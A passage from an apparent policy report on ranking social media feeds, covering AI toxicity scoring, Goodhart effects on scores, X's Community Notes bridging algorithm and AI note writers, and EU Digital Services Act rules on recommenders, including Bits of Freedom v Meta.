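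GPT-4's totals still correlated with the researchers' at 0.75. Its agreement with them (an alpha of 0.78) was not far below the two researchers' agreement with each other (0.895). A feed ranked by GPT-4's scores also reduced hostility about as much as one ranked by the human scores. Agreement was much worse on the scale for undemocratic practices, where alpha was slightly below zero. The researchers had given 99% of the test posts a 1 on this scale, but GPT-4 matched their rating on only 72.5%, so it must have rated about a quarter of the posts too high. Jia and colleagues blame the rarity of the trait, but the instruction to give a 2 for mere insults probably contributed too.

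The total held up because most of its variation came from other scales. It is a reasonable measure of political hostility, but a legislature that cared mainly about attacks on elections would be relying on its weakest scale.

A newer test, in *Alexandria* (2025), compared a model with individual people. Five people rated how strongly posts expressed each of 12 values, on a scale from 0 to 2, and their rounded average was used as the right answer. The model was off by 0.45 points, and a single human rater was off by 0.61. The model was therefore at least as good as one person at predicting how an average reader sees a post. This measure does not account for readers who understand a post differently from the majority.

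### Dialect, irony and language

The longest record of such problems comes from Perspective, a free Jigsaw tool that has scored text for toxicity since 2017. Early slides on Data Council's site show that the harmless sentence "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82 out of 1. Abusive comments in the training data mentioned gay people so often that the model learned to associate the word "gay" with toxicity. Jigsaw added 4,620 harmless examples to correct the imbalance.

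Other biases remained. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the tool. Perspective wrongly flagged African American English and slurs that groups had reclaimed, and it missed implied hatred. It scored German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. When Gervais and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of Congress, the best F1 score was 0.33 out of a possible 1. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that were uncivil with the share of uncivil posts that the tool found.

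Irony is hard to score because the words alone don't show what the writer meant. Perspective scored each text without the surrounding conversation, so a user who quoted an insult to mock it could get the same score as the person who wrote it. Human raters also have difficulty without context, and Schmer-Galunder and colleagues recommend showing them the comments before and after. Challenging Stereotypes, an entry in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, avoided the problem by excluding posts that a model judged likely to be sarcastic on X and Facebook, or satirical on Reddit. That works for choosing posts to add to a feed, but a platform that ranks everything users write has to score ironic posts too.

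These errors affect some groups much more than others. If a law made platforms demote uncivil posts and they used a tool like Perspective, speakers of African American English would lose readers even when their posts were no ruder than anyone else's. An average agreement figure for the whole platform could hide this, so a regulator would need separate figures for each language and dialect.

### When the measuring tool disappears

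Perspective is still running in early December 2026 but will shut down on December 31. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and its users included publishers such as the New York Times. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers users no direct help moving to another tool. A law that defined civil speech by a Perspective score would have no working test from January.

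Such a law would have been unreliable even earlier, because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a standard collection of texts with a later version and found that the number labelled toxic had fallen by 49%. If a rule had capped the share of toxic posts in a feed, a platform well over the limit could have come into compliance when the model was retrained, without changing its feed.

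Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can compare new tools with Perspective, but the archive can't be used to score new posts. They find that no existing classifier has both a fixed, citable version and a clear statement of what it measures and where it stops being valid. Prompted language models don't solve the problem by themselves, because changing the model or the prompt can change the scores.

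A law would last longer if it named the trait to be measured instead of a particular scoring program. A regulator could commission human ratings of a sample of posts and require any scoring program to match those ratings to a minimum level in each language. The platform could then replace its program at any time, as long as the new one passed. The regulator would have to keep some of the sample secret, or companies could train their programs to pass the test.

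### What selection does to an imperfect score

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less trustworthy once people are rewarded for doing well on it. Some of the problem arises before anyone changes their behaviour, because choosing the highest-scoring posts also selects posts whose scores are too high.

Suppose each post has a true value, such as its accuracy, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The platform sees only a score, which is the true value plus an independent error that also has a standard deviation of 1. The true values and the errors both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.

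If the platform could see true value, the best 1% of posts would average 2.67. The score varies more than the value does. Its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41, and the top 1% by score have an average score of 2.67 × 1.41 = 3.77. Since value and error vary equally, on average half of a high score is value and half is luck. The selected posts therefore have an average true value of only about 1.9. In general:

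average true value of the top 1% = 2.67 ÷ √(1 + error variance)

Now suppose that creators learn what raises the score. Some write longer posts, others add polite phrases, and the error variance quadruples to 4. The average true value falls to 2.67 ÷ √5, or about 1.2. The same calculation for other cut-offs gives these averages:

| Posts selected | If value were visible | By score | By score, after creators adapt |
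|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Top 1% | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

Stricter selection still finds better posts, but it widens the gap between the posts the platform gets and the best it could have had. This gap also depends on how good the score is. If human ratings are the true value, a correlation of 0.75, like that of GPT-4's totals in the Jia study, would give the top 1% an average true value of about 2.0. The correlation of 0.54 for ChatGPT's ratings of news outlets would give about 1.4. These figures are rough because real scores don't follow an exact bell curve.

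The model also overstates how well the score works, because it treats gaming as random noise. In practice, the people who work hardest to raise their scores may have little else to offer. Suppose 1% of posts come from creators who have learned to add 6 points to their scores without adding any value, while everyone else posts as before. Their posts would make up almost nine-tenths of the top 1% by score, and the average true value of that top 1% would fall from 1.9 to about 0.4. A platform could test its score on a random sample of posts, find that it works well for 99% of them, and still fill its feeds mostly with the other 1%.

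### Making a score harder to game

Combining several measures helps when they make different mistakes. The average of four scores with independent errors has a quarter of the error variance of a single score, which raises the true value of the top 1% from 1.9 to 2.4. If all four share the same error, averaging leaves that value at 1.9. Jia and colleagues' eight scales are less independent than they look, because name-calling and exaggeration count in several of them. Stray and colleagues found that their classifiers for scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation gave very similar results, and averaged them into one. Combining different kinds of evidence is safer, because a writer who learns to sound reasonable can fool a classifier for reasoning without improving a publisher's record with fact-checkers.

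When creators find new tricks that people can recognize but the program can't, the platform can have raters label recent posts and retrain the program on those labels. This need not cost much. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues planned for eight raters working 17 hours a week for ten weeks at $15 an hour, or about $20,000 in basic wages. At the same rates, repeating the work in all 18 languages that Perspective covered would cost less than $400,000. But new labels don't help against posts that also fool the raters, and retraining changes what a given score means. The platform would have to score a fixed set of old posts with every version of the program so that outsiders could tell whether a change in scores came from the feed or the program.

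Human panels are too slow to score every post, but they are good at detecting when a score has stopped working. They should rate posts from the top of the ranking, where errors concentrate. In the example above, a few hundred of those posts would be enough to distinguish an average value of 1.9 from 1.2, even with noisy individual ratings. People can also judge a whole feed. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) re-ranked X users' own feeds by a single value, such as one the user considered important, and found that users could tell the result apart from their usual feed more often than chance. A panel would need members from across the political spectrum to keep its own political bias out of the test.

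Putting a low weight on the score limits what a creator can gain by gaming it. Suppose a platform adds the score to an engagement prediction that varies as much as true value does but is unrelated to it. With a weight of 1, the top 1% of posts have an average true value of 1.5, which falls to 1.1 after creators adapt. With a weight of 0.5, the average is 1.1 before any adaptation. If the lower weight keeps creators from adapting, it therefore does as well as the higher weight does after they adapt. If they adapt anyway, the average drops to 0.9, and the higher weight would have been better.

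This is difficult for regulators because a company that wanted to comply with a rule while changing as little as possible would also choose a low weight. A regulator could ask for evidence of gaming, such as falling panel ratings of the top posts, before accepting a reduction in the weight.

The evidence favours supporters of a mandate on whether a program can score these values at all, at least for political hostility in American English. The sceptics have the better case against writing a particular score into law, because scores are biased across dialects and languages, and Perspective has changed over time and is now shutting down. Nobody has yet shown how quickly a deliberation score becomes less accurate when a whole platform ranks by it. A year-long trial of a new ranking in whole countries would also show this, if a politically mixed panel rated several hundred of the top-scoring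 posts each month. If the panel's ratings held steady while creators competed for the top places, much of the worry about gaming would prove exaggerated.

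## Community Notes as a test of bridging

Community Notes, the system of user-written corrections on X, began in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Since March 2022, a bridging algorithm has chosen which proposed corrections the public sees. The feed experiments described earlier lasted months at most and relied on volunteers, whereas Community Notes has run for years with about 1.5 million raters, some of whom have tried to cheat. It is therefore the best evidence of how a bridging score holds up in everyday use, although the score selects notes rather than ranking posts.

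### From a proposed note to a visible one

New contributors start by rating other people's notes. Under the rules Twitter announced in 2022, they needed an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and no recent rule violations. Their rating score began at zero. As *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) explains, this score rises when someone's ratings match the status that notes eventually receive, and falls when they don't. Contributors can write notes once their score reaches five. Those who repeatedly write notes that others find unhelpful can temporarily lose the ability to write more.

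A note is usually one or two sentences with a link to a source. Contributors rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the algorithm records as 1, 0.5 or 0. The algorithm labels the note "helpful", "not helpful" or "needs more ratings". X shows a note to everyone only if enough contributors with different points of view have rated it helpful. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that X recalculates the scores every hour, briefly holds back a note that has just passed, and locks its status after two weeks.

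X publishes the code for Community Notes and, with a 48-hour delay, the ratings, so outsiders can rerun the scoring. They can't do this with X's feed because its predictions depend on users' private activity.

### How the score separates agreement from popularity

At first, Birdwatch counted votes, and a note passed if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". A large group with one point of view could supply that share by itself. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model that replaced the vote. It predicts each rating as follows:

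predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The overall mean reflects how favourable ratings are in general, and the rater intercept reflects how generous one person is. The rater factor is a person's position on a scale of viewpoints, which the model infers from past ratings without data on anyone's party. People who usually disagree end up at opposite ends. The note factor shows which end a note appeals to. The note intercept, which is the bridging score, measures how helpful people find the note beyond what their generosity and viewpoint would predict.

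Suppose the overall mean is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, so their intercepts are 0, and the rater factors are +1 on one side and −1 on the other. Nine people on the plus side rate a partisan note 1, and one person on the minus side rates it 0. The model then has to satisfy two equations:

0.5 + note intercept + note factor = 1

0.5 + note intercept − note factor = 0

Adding the two equations gives a note intercept of 0, so the note factor must be 0.5. Suppose instead that a note has support from both sides, with nine of the ten raters on each side choosing "helpful" and one choosing "not helpful". Each side then averages 0.9, and setting both equations equal to 0.9 gives an intercept of 0.4 and a factor of 0.

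| | Plus side's average | Minus side's average | Overall average | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shared note | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |

Both notes would have passed the old vote. Another 90 supporters from the plus side would raise the partisan note's average to 0.99 but leave its intercept at 0.

#### Why the penalties differ

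This example leaves out the penalties that the model applies to large intercepts and factors. These penalties matter most when one side hasn't rated a note. Suppose many people on the plus side rate a note 1 and nobody on the minus side rates it. The note intercept and note factor must add up to 0.5, but the ratings don't show how to divide that total, so the note might be excellent or might just suit the people who saw it.

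The algorithm chooses the split with the smallest penalty, which is 0.15 times the square of the intercept plus 0.03 times the square of the factor. Because the intercept is penalized five times as heavily, the best split gives 0.42 to the factor and 0.08 to the intercept. If the two penalties were swapped, the intercept would be 0.42, and the note would pass X's threshold of 0.40 with support from one side alone. With the actual penalties, a note can get a high intercept only if viewpoint can't explain its support, which usually means that people on both sides rated it helpful. On X, most rater factors lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so the algorithm separates viewpoint from broader support less sharply. If the supporters all had a factor of 0.5, the intercept would be 0.22, still well below the threshold.

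Laprevotte reports that the threshold and both penalties were still the same in November 2026. A note's factor must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The intercept penalty also has the same effect as giving every note about nine extra ratings that show no sign of helpfulness. The shared note in the example has 20 ratings, so its intercept would fall from 0.40 to about 0.28, and X wouldn't show it. To reach the threshold, a note's ratings must exceed what the rest of the model predicts by an average of 0.76 if there are 10 of them, but only 0.44 if there are 100. Since late 2025, X has run an additional scoring model that can approve notes with fewer ratings.

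### Did bridging choose better notes than voting?

Wojcik and colleagues tested the algorithm on Twitter users who were not contributors. Some saw a potentially misleading tweet alone, and others saw it with a note. In a December 2021 survey, notes chosen by bridging algorithms made people 41% less likely to agree with the tweet, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old voting system. But the researchers also used this survey to choose the algorithm from several candidates, which tends to exaggerate the winner's effect. A survey of 15,935 people in April 2022 found a 26% reduction. It included no notes chosen by vote, so it couldn't confirm that bridging did better.

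In the December survey, Republicans rated the bridging algorithm's notes about 10 percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by simpler methods, while Democrats rated them about 3 points more helpful. However, nearly 80% of Democrats but only about half of Republicans found the algorithm's notes helpful, even though contributors with different rating histories had agreed on them.

The new rule may also have changed how contributors rated. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, report that polarization fell when Twitter switched to bridging. Twitter had announced the change publicly and in a banner on the rating page, so contributors could know that support from one side was no longer enough. If they rated differently for that reason, this is a small example of the adaptation Ovadya expects from a feed that ranks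 for bridging.

### After a note appears

Notes substantially reduce the spread of the posts they appear on. A 2025 paper by Isaac Slaughter and colleagues in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences compared posts that received a note with a synthetic control, a weighted combination of other posts that estimates what would have happened without the note. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run Community Notes at X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that this study found a 46% drop in reposts after the note appeared. They also cite a study led by Yuwei Chuai, which found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and raised the odds that authors deleted them by 103%.

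Researchers at the University of Rochester found a smaller effect on deletions. Authors were 32% more likely to delete a post with a public note than one whose notes had stayed private. The comparison group may partly explain the smaller effect, because those posts had also drawn criticism from contributors.

These effects haven't produced a clear change across the platform. Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, found no significant reduction in reposts or likes of misleading posts as Twitter extended the programme to more users. They suggest that notes come too late to affect the early stage, when posts spread fastest.

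The two findings can both be true. Laprevotte cites research showing that notes have typically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement. If a false post would get 1,000 reposts and a note appears after the first 800, a 46% reduction prevents 92 of the remaining 200, or about 9% of the total. If only one misleading post in ten gets a visible note, and those posts spread about as widely as the rest, total reposts of misleading posts fall by less than 1%. A study of the whole platform could easily miss an effect that small, even if every visible note worked as well as Slaughter and colleagues found.

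### Late notes and missing notes

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and its note, while Laprevotte cites an average of 26 hours. When ISD sampled popular false claims about two American hurricanes in 2024, only 10% had a visible note, and those notes took an average of 46 hours to appear. Professional fact-checkers aren't necessarily faster. During the 2022 US midterms, their articles appeared a median of four days after the false stories they addressed.

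Most notes never appear. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that contributors had written 1.85 million notes by January 2025. X had labelled 7.9% of them helpful and 4.0% not helpful, and the other 88.1% still needed more ratings. In October 2026, NewsGuard looked at X posts that spread false claims about the midterms and found no note on 93.1% of them (EconoTimes, *NewsGuard Says X Left 93.1% of False Midterm Claims Unflagged*, 2026).

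Many Community Notes fail because too few people rate them. Laprevotte rebuilt X's main scoring model and found 529,847 waiting notes that met all its conditions except the 0.40 threshold. About a third had ratings favourable enough to pass eventually, but not enough of them. Among the older notes in this group, 44% received no further ratings from eligible contributors after their first day. Partisan vetoes, which critics often blame, also stop some notes. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, argues that partisans can block accurate notes on obvious falsehoods, even when thousands of people vote.

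X could show some of these notes under a different rule. Laprevotte proposes showing a note if its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes that X has already approved. The measures include the support and opposition from each side. On notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, this rule would have added 35,945 to the 91,670 that X showed, an increase of 39%. Contributors whom X had asked at random for ratings rated the added notes helpful 85.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for the notes X showed. For notes that both systems approved, the new rule was faster by a median of only 0.9 hours.

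X faces this kind of choice whichever rule it uses. A lower bar for publishing notes means more corrections but also more weak ones. Wojcik and colleagues set the bar high because they considered a bad public note worse than a missing one.

### Does agreement produce accuracy?

The notes that do appear seem to be mostly accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines that judged 97% of them entirely accurate. That is a strong result on a divisive subject, but contributors can often link to authoritative sources on medical claims. Notes about a politician's motives or a disputed video might be less accurate.

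The formula doesn't measure truth, so accuracy depends on contributors checking sources and being willing to reward a sound correction of their own side. Research that Miller and colleagues review finds that notes on common false stories tend to build on professional fact-checks. If platforms stop paying for fact-checking because they have notes, they may weaken one of the sources that make the notes accurate.

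### Coordinated raters

Bridging makes it harder to cheat by numbers alone, since extra votes from one side add little. But people who coordinate can imitate agreement between the two sides. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, used historical data to estimate how often this could succeed. They estimated that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could have lifted up to 10.7% of the lower-scoring notes over the threshold. The estimate covers only the central scoring model, without X's other protections, and X has since added defences against such manipulation.

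Blocking a note appears to be easier than getting one approved. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated 5–20% of raters could suppress helpful notes they targeted. In Laprevotte's own tests, a single established account blocked 24.4% of the notes it targeted, while five accounts working together got only 4.0% of theirs approved. The proposed precedent rule would reduce the share blocked to 5.6% but raise the share falsely approved to 17.7%.

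Some people have openly tried to get notes removed. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers whose owner, known as Shadow of Ezra, posted an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy on X. A note refuting the claim reached helpful status after about three hours. The owner then asked subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its helpful status. Journalists found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the change, since notes can also lose their status as ordinary ratings come in.

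### When AI writes the notes

Since September 2025, X has allowed outside developers to run AI programs that write notes, while human contributors still rate them. A new program must first submit 50 test notes, and at least 95% must contain working links. It must also pass automated checks for abuse and opinion. X then sets the program's daily limit by its score, which is the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share rated not helpful. A program that scores 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20% can submit 500. Human writers average about 1.4% on a similar measure.

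The number of helpful notes per day has risen by 86% since the programs arrived. Most of the AI notes come from X. Its Community Writer, which uses versions of X's Grok model, wrote 41% of all notes proposed in June 2026 and 52% of those rated helpful. Its notes received only 22% of contributors' ratings. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human ones. DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the system.

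These programs can reduce delays, since X's writer is often the first to propose a note, but notes must still wait for human ratings, which are already scarce. Of the notes still waiting, 54% have fewer than ten ratings, and in practice a note needs at least ten to pass.

X's AI note writer is also an early example of a program that optimizes for a bridging score at scale. It predicts which posts will get a helpful note, filters out drafts that are unlikely to be rated helpful, and deletes notes that are doing badly. This saves contributors' time, but it could also lead the program to skip false claims on which the two sides are unlikely to agree. The daily limits give outside developers an incentive to avoid these claims too. The number of helpful notes could therefore keep rising while the most divisive falsehoods go uncorrected. Outsiders could check for this by comparing the topics of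 AI notes with the topics of posts on which users request notes.

Contributors still control which notes X shows, but they now choose largely from notes written by the company's own software. X's staff have released that software for others to inspect. A regulator that relied on notes as an independent check on a platform would still need to check who wrote them.

### Meta's version

Meta introduced Community Notes in the United States in 2025 and ended its fact-checking programme there. YouTube and TikTok have tested similar systems. Meta's *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, describes a process much like X's. Contributors must be over 18, and their ratings start to count after they have rated ten notes. Meta publishes a note when people who have disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. Meta doesn't restrict the reach of a post that gets a note, whereas it did restrict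 posts that its fact-checkers rated "false".

Meta says that 1.4 million people have signed up as contributors, that it has published more than 50,000 notes, and that more than 200 million people in the US saw a note in July 2026. Mündges compares the 50,000 notes with the 49 million pieces of content in the EU that Meta gave fact-checking labels in 2025. This comparison overstates the difference, because the EU figure counts every copy that received a label, while one note can have many readers. Mündges attributes the gap mainly to each copy of a post needing its own note, but Meta's rules now let contributors approve a note for nearly identical posts as well. Even so, contributors need time to agree, whereas Meta's software could label a copy as soon as it recognized a false claim.

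Laprevotte also cites a March 2026 opinion from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. The Board found that Meta had published only 6% of proposed notes, and that the system was too slow and too easy to manipulate to extend to other countries. In September, Meta began tests in 16 Latin American countries, where fact-checkers continue to work and the public can't yet see any notes. Meta has not said what results would count as success.

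The November 2026 midterms were the first nationwide US vote since Meta ended fact-checking in the country. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that some of the notes corrected politicians, while others weren't really fact-checks. Notes that only add context may be useful, but counting them as corrections would overstate how well the system replaces fact-checkers. Outsiders can't examine Meta's scoring as they can X's, because Meta keeps its version of the algorithm closed.

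### From notes to feeds

A platform that wanted to rank its feed this way would have to solve problems that Community Notes doesn't have. Contributors rate notes deliberately, and "not helpful" is one of the options. A feed relies mostly on implicit signals, and someone who scrolls past a post may dislike it or may be in a hurry. Feeds also show posts mainly to people who are likely to engage with them, so people on the other side often have no chance to approve or object. And a feed has to place a new post within seconds, while a decision on a note can take a day. The platform would have to predict agreement, as the Diverse Approval ranking did in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, or leave most new posts without a bridging score.

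The effects of notes are also evidence about labels rather than ranking. Meta does not change the reach of a post that gets a note, so any fall in sharing must come from readers who see the note and decide not to share the post. A feed that ranked by bridging would change which posts people saw in the first place, and the research on notes does not show how readers or writers would respond to that.

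X and Meta also adopted notes voluntarily, so their use of notes can't show what a company would do if notes were required. At Meta, notes replaced work the company had been paying for, whereas bridging in a feed would probably reduce engagement. A company that opposed a law on notes could weaken the system in many ways without removing bridging. It could raise the threshold from 0.40 to 0.50, stop asking people for ratings, or hold notes back for a day. Each change would leave fewer notes on posts while they were spreading, and the company could defend each one as a precaution against bad notes.

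Community Notes settles one technical point in favour of those who want mandates by showing that a company can compute agreement across divides for millions of items from ratings alone. Outsiders can check the calculation if the company publishes the data. Sceptics can point out that the method works well on each post it reaches but has had little measurable effect on X as a whole. Notes also reduce the spread of false posts without any change to the feed's objective, which gives some support to those who would rather regulate features than ranking.

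X could measure the platform-wide effect better by asking many more people for ratings in some randomly chosen countries. More notes would appear there, and sooner, and researchers could see whether false posts spread less overall. To test bridging in a feed, a platform would have to ask for deliberate ratings of ordinary posts and use the resulting scores in its ranking.

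## What the Digital Services Act requires of recommenders, and what has followed

X and Meta adopted Community Notes voluntarily. The Digital Services Act (DSA) shows how companies behave when a law imposes duties on their recommenders. The EU adopted it in October 2022, and it has applied in full since 17 February 2024. Its strictest rules cover very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, is the main enforcer of these rules.

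### What the articles say

Several articles of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) apply to recommenders. Article 27 requires all but the smallest online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, including which criteria matter most in deciding what a user sees and why some matter more than others. If a platform offers several ways of ordering items, it must let users switch between them at any time, using a control they can easily reach from the feed.

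Under Article 27, the platform in the earlier example, which gives a reply ten times the weight of a like, would have to disclose that replies count for more than likes and give a reason, perhaps that replies keep conversations going. It wouldn't have to disclose the weights themselves, so the same disclosure would still be accurate if the platform doubled the reply weight. Article 27 also doesn't restrict which objective a company chooses.

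Article 28 requires platforms that minors can use to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. It also bans these platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors. The ban doesn't cover ranking, so it doesn't stop a platform from profiling a 14-year-old to pick the next video. The article doesn't mention recommenders, but a regulator could argue that a particular ranking makes a service unsafe for minors.

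Articles 34 and 35 apply only to very large platforms and search engines. Under Article 34, companies must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year. *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* (Isola, 2026) groups these risks into four categories: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to democratic processes and public security, and harm to public health, minors and people's well-being. Companies must consider how the design of their recommenders affects each risk. Article 35 requires them to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they find, which may include testing and adapting their recommender systems.

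These two articles offer the most direct way to regulate the default feed's objective, but they specify harms to reduce, and the company makes the first choice of how to reduce them. The threshold also varies by type of harm. For elections, public health and minors, any "actual or foreseeable" negative effect counts, whereas for a person's physical and mental well-being the consequences must be "serious". Feeling slightly worse after an hour of videos probably wouldn't meet that threshold for an adult.

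Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer, for each recommender, at least one option that doesn't use profiling. Instagram therefore needs such an option for its short videos as well as its main feed. The article restricts the signals this option can use, but it doesn't regulate what the option should rank for, and it doesn't restrict the usual feed.

A platform could fulfil all these duties and still put post A, which provokes replies, above post B, which people on both sides approve of. It would explain in its terms that replies count heavily, offer a chronological feed as an alternative, and report that it had reduced any serious risks. The Commission could dispute that report, but only by connecting the ranking to one of the harms in Article 34. It couldn't object merely because B was more accurate or did more to bridge a divide. None of the articles requires a platform to rank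 for accuracy, deliberation, bridging or even the satisfaction of its users.

### The feed without profiling

The most visible result of the DSA is an extra feed without personalization. Reviglio and Fabbri report that by October 2024, users of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok could turn personalization off. Those who kept it on had few ways to shape it. TikTok mainly let them filter out particular words and hashtags, and Meta offered similar filters and a short list of reasons for disliking a post. Reviglio and Fabbri doubt that a completely unpersonalized feed is much use to anyone, and suggest letting people choose what share of their feed the platform personalizes.

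In *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), Amazon asked an EU court to cancel its designation as a very large platform or, failing that, to free it from obligations that included offering a recommender option not based on profiling. The court dismissed the case in November 2025.

There appears to be no published figure for how many people in the EU use these feeds. In August 2025, two years after the first platforms had to provide them, the Commission invited bids for research on how users interact with recommenders, including how often they switch to an option without profiling, according to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026). Figures from elsewhere differ widely. On most platforms no more than a few percent of people use any ranking control, but 24% of the Americans in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had been using X's chronological feed, which has its own tab at the top of the screen.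 The paid volunteers in that study weren't typical users, but the gap suggests that take-up depends partly on how easily people can find the option.

### Bits of Freedom v Meta

Meta switched users who had chosen the non-profiled feed on Facebook or Instagram back to the profiled one whenever they closed the app or moved to another section of it. They had to choose the non-profiled feed again each time.

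In April 2025 Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights organization, and several other European groups complained about Meta to the regulator in Ireland, where the company has its EU subsidiary. Bits of Freedom then asked Meta to respect users' choices. When Meta refused and talks failed, Bits of Freedom sued in Amsterdam. It used summary proceedings, a fast procedure for urgent cases, because the Netherlands was about to hold a parliamentary election.

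On 2 October 2025, the District Court of Amsterdam ruled that Meta had broken Article 27 by making the option of a feed without profiling hard to reach in several parts of its apps (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*). It also found that resetting the user's choice was a "dark pattern", an interface that manipulates users, which Article 25 forbids. Having to choose repeatedly tires people out until they stop. Meta had treated switching sections of the app as a request to resume profiling. The court rejected this because a person who has deliberately picked a feed doesn't revoke that choice by opening a different page.

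The court ordered Meta to keep each Dutch user's choice until the user changed it. It also told the company to make the option as easy to find as the one in its comment sections, where a single tap switches between "For you" and "Latest". If Meta didn't comply within two weeks, it would owe €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

Meta argued that the changes would take at least six to twelve months, and that any order should end with the election because the matter would no longer be urgent after that. Fabbri points out that together these arguments meant Meta would never have had to comply. Court of Appeal Amsterdam's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) records that the court suspended enforcement for a time, and the deadline moved to 31 December, two months after the vote. Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, which was roughly half the minimum time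 it had said it needed. About 4% of users kept the old interface until at least mid-March, which Meta said was necessary to fix bugs.

Meta dropped most of its objections the day before the appeal hearing and mainly disputed that the case was urgent. On 10 March 2026 the appeal court upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. The court reasoned that the old maximum was "an insufficient incentive for compliance" (quoted in Bits of Freedom, 2026). At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the old maximum after 50 days and paid nothing more for continuing to disobey the order.

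Reuters reported in March that Meta was confident it complied with the DSA and planned to contest the ruling in full proceedings. Meta also maintains that the Commission and other European regulators, not national courts, should decide such questions. In May Bits of Freedom announced that Meta had taken the summary case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will examine only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. Dutch users may get the old design back if Meta wins, and courts in other EU countries may follow the Dutch reading if it loses.

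The ruling affected who sees the profiled feed, because a user's choice of feed now lasts, but it didn't change how that feed is ranked. A national court issued it at the request of a private organization. Fabbri notes that the Commission had still not officially interpreted what an accessible control must look like. Fabbri suspects that the Commission prefers to tell platforms their designs fall short and wait for the next version, because if it described a compliant feed, platforms could easily challenge the description on technical grounds.

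### Equal presentation

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, has since issued guidance on how the EU's general data-protection law (the GDPR) applies to the DSA's duties. In *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted in final form on 17 September 2026, the Board says that platforms should present profiled and non-profiled feeds equally, should not nudge people towards the profiled one, and should honour users' choices. It says platforms should also stop collecting and processing personal data to profile a person while that person has the non-profiled feed on. The summary of the September 2025 draft, in EDPB (2025), covered all of these points except the duty to honour choices. The Amsterdam ruling came between the draft and the final version.

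To present the two feeds equally, a platform would probably have to ask users which one they want, instead of starting with the profiled feed and leaving the other in a menu. Meta's experience with hidden like counts suggests this could matter a lot, since few users turned the setting on but many kept it when it was the default. If users were asked to choose, the share picking the non-profiled feed would probably fall between the shares using it under each default.

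The limit on data collection makes choosing the chronological feed more meaningful for users, but it also gives companies another reason to discourage that choice. At present, if a user tries the chronological feed for six months, the platform can still collect data on what they watch and like. If the platform has to stop profiling, it loses six months of that data as well as some of the user's time, and the profiled feed will be out of date if the user returns.

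Meta objected to both points in its response to the draft, arguing that neither the DSA nor the GDPR requires equal presentation or an end to profiling while the option is on. The Board's guidelines interpret existing law, so a court could agree with Meta. The guidelines will still influence the national authorities that enforce the GDPR.

Another passage could eventually affect the default feed. The GDPR restricts purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people, and usually allows them only with explicit consent, when they are necessary for a contract, or when a law permits them. The Board says it can't rule out that a recommender's choice of content is sometimes such a decision, notably when it can have serious consequences for someone. If a court agreed, a platform might need a user's explicit consent before using a profile to show certain material,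 but this reasoning wouldn't require the platform to rank for any particular objective instead.

### TikTok and addictive design

The Commission opened its main case against TikTok on 19 February 2024, two days after the DSA began to apply in full. It took almost two years to issue a preliminary finding on the recommender. Such a finding is the Commission's provisional view that a platform has broken the law, and the company can inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission decides.

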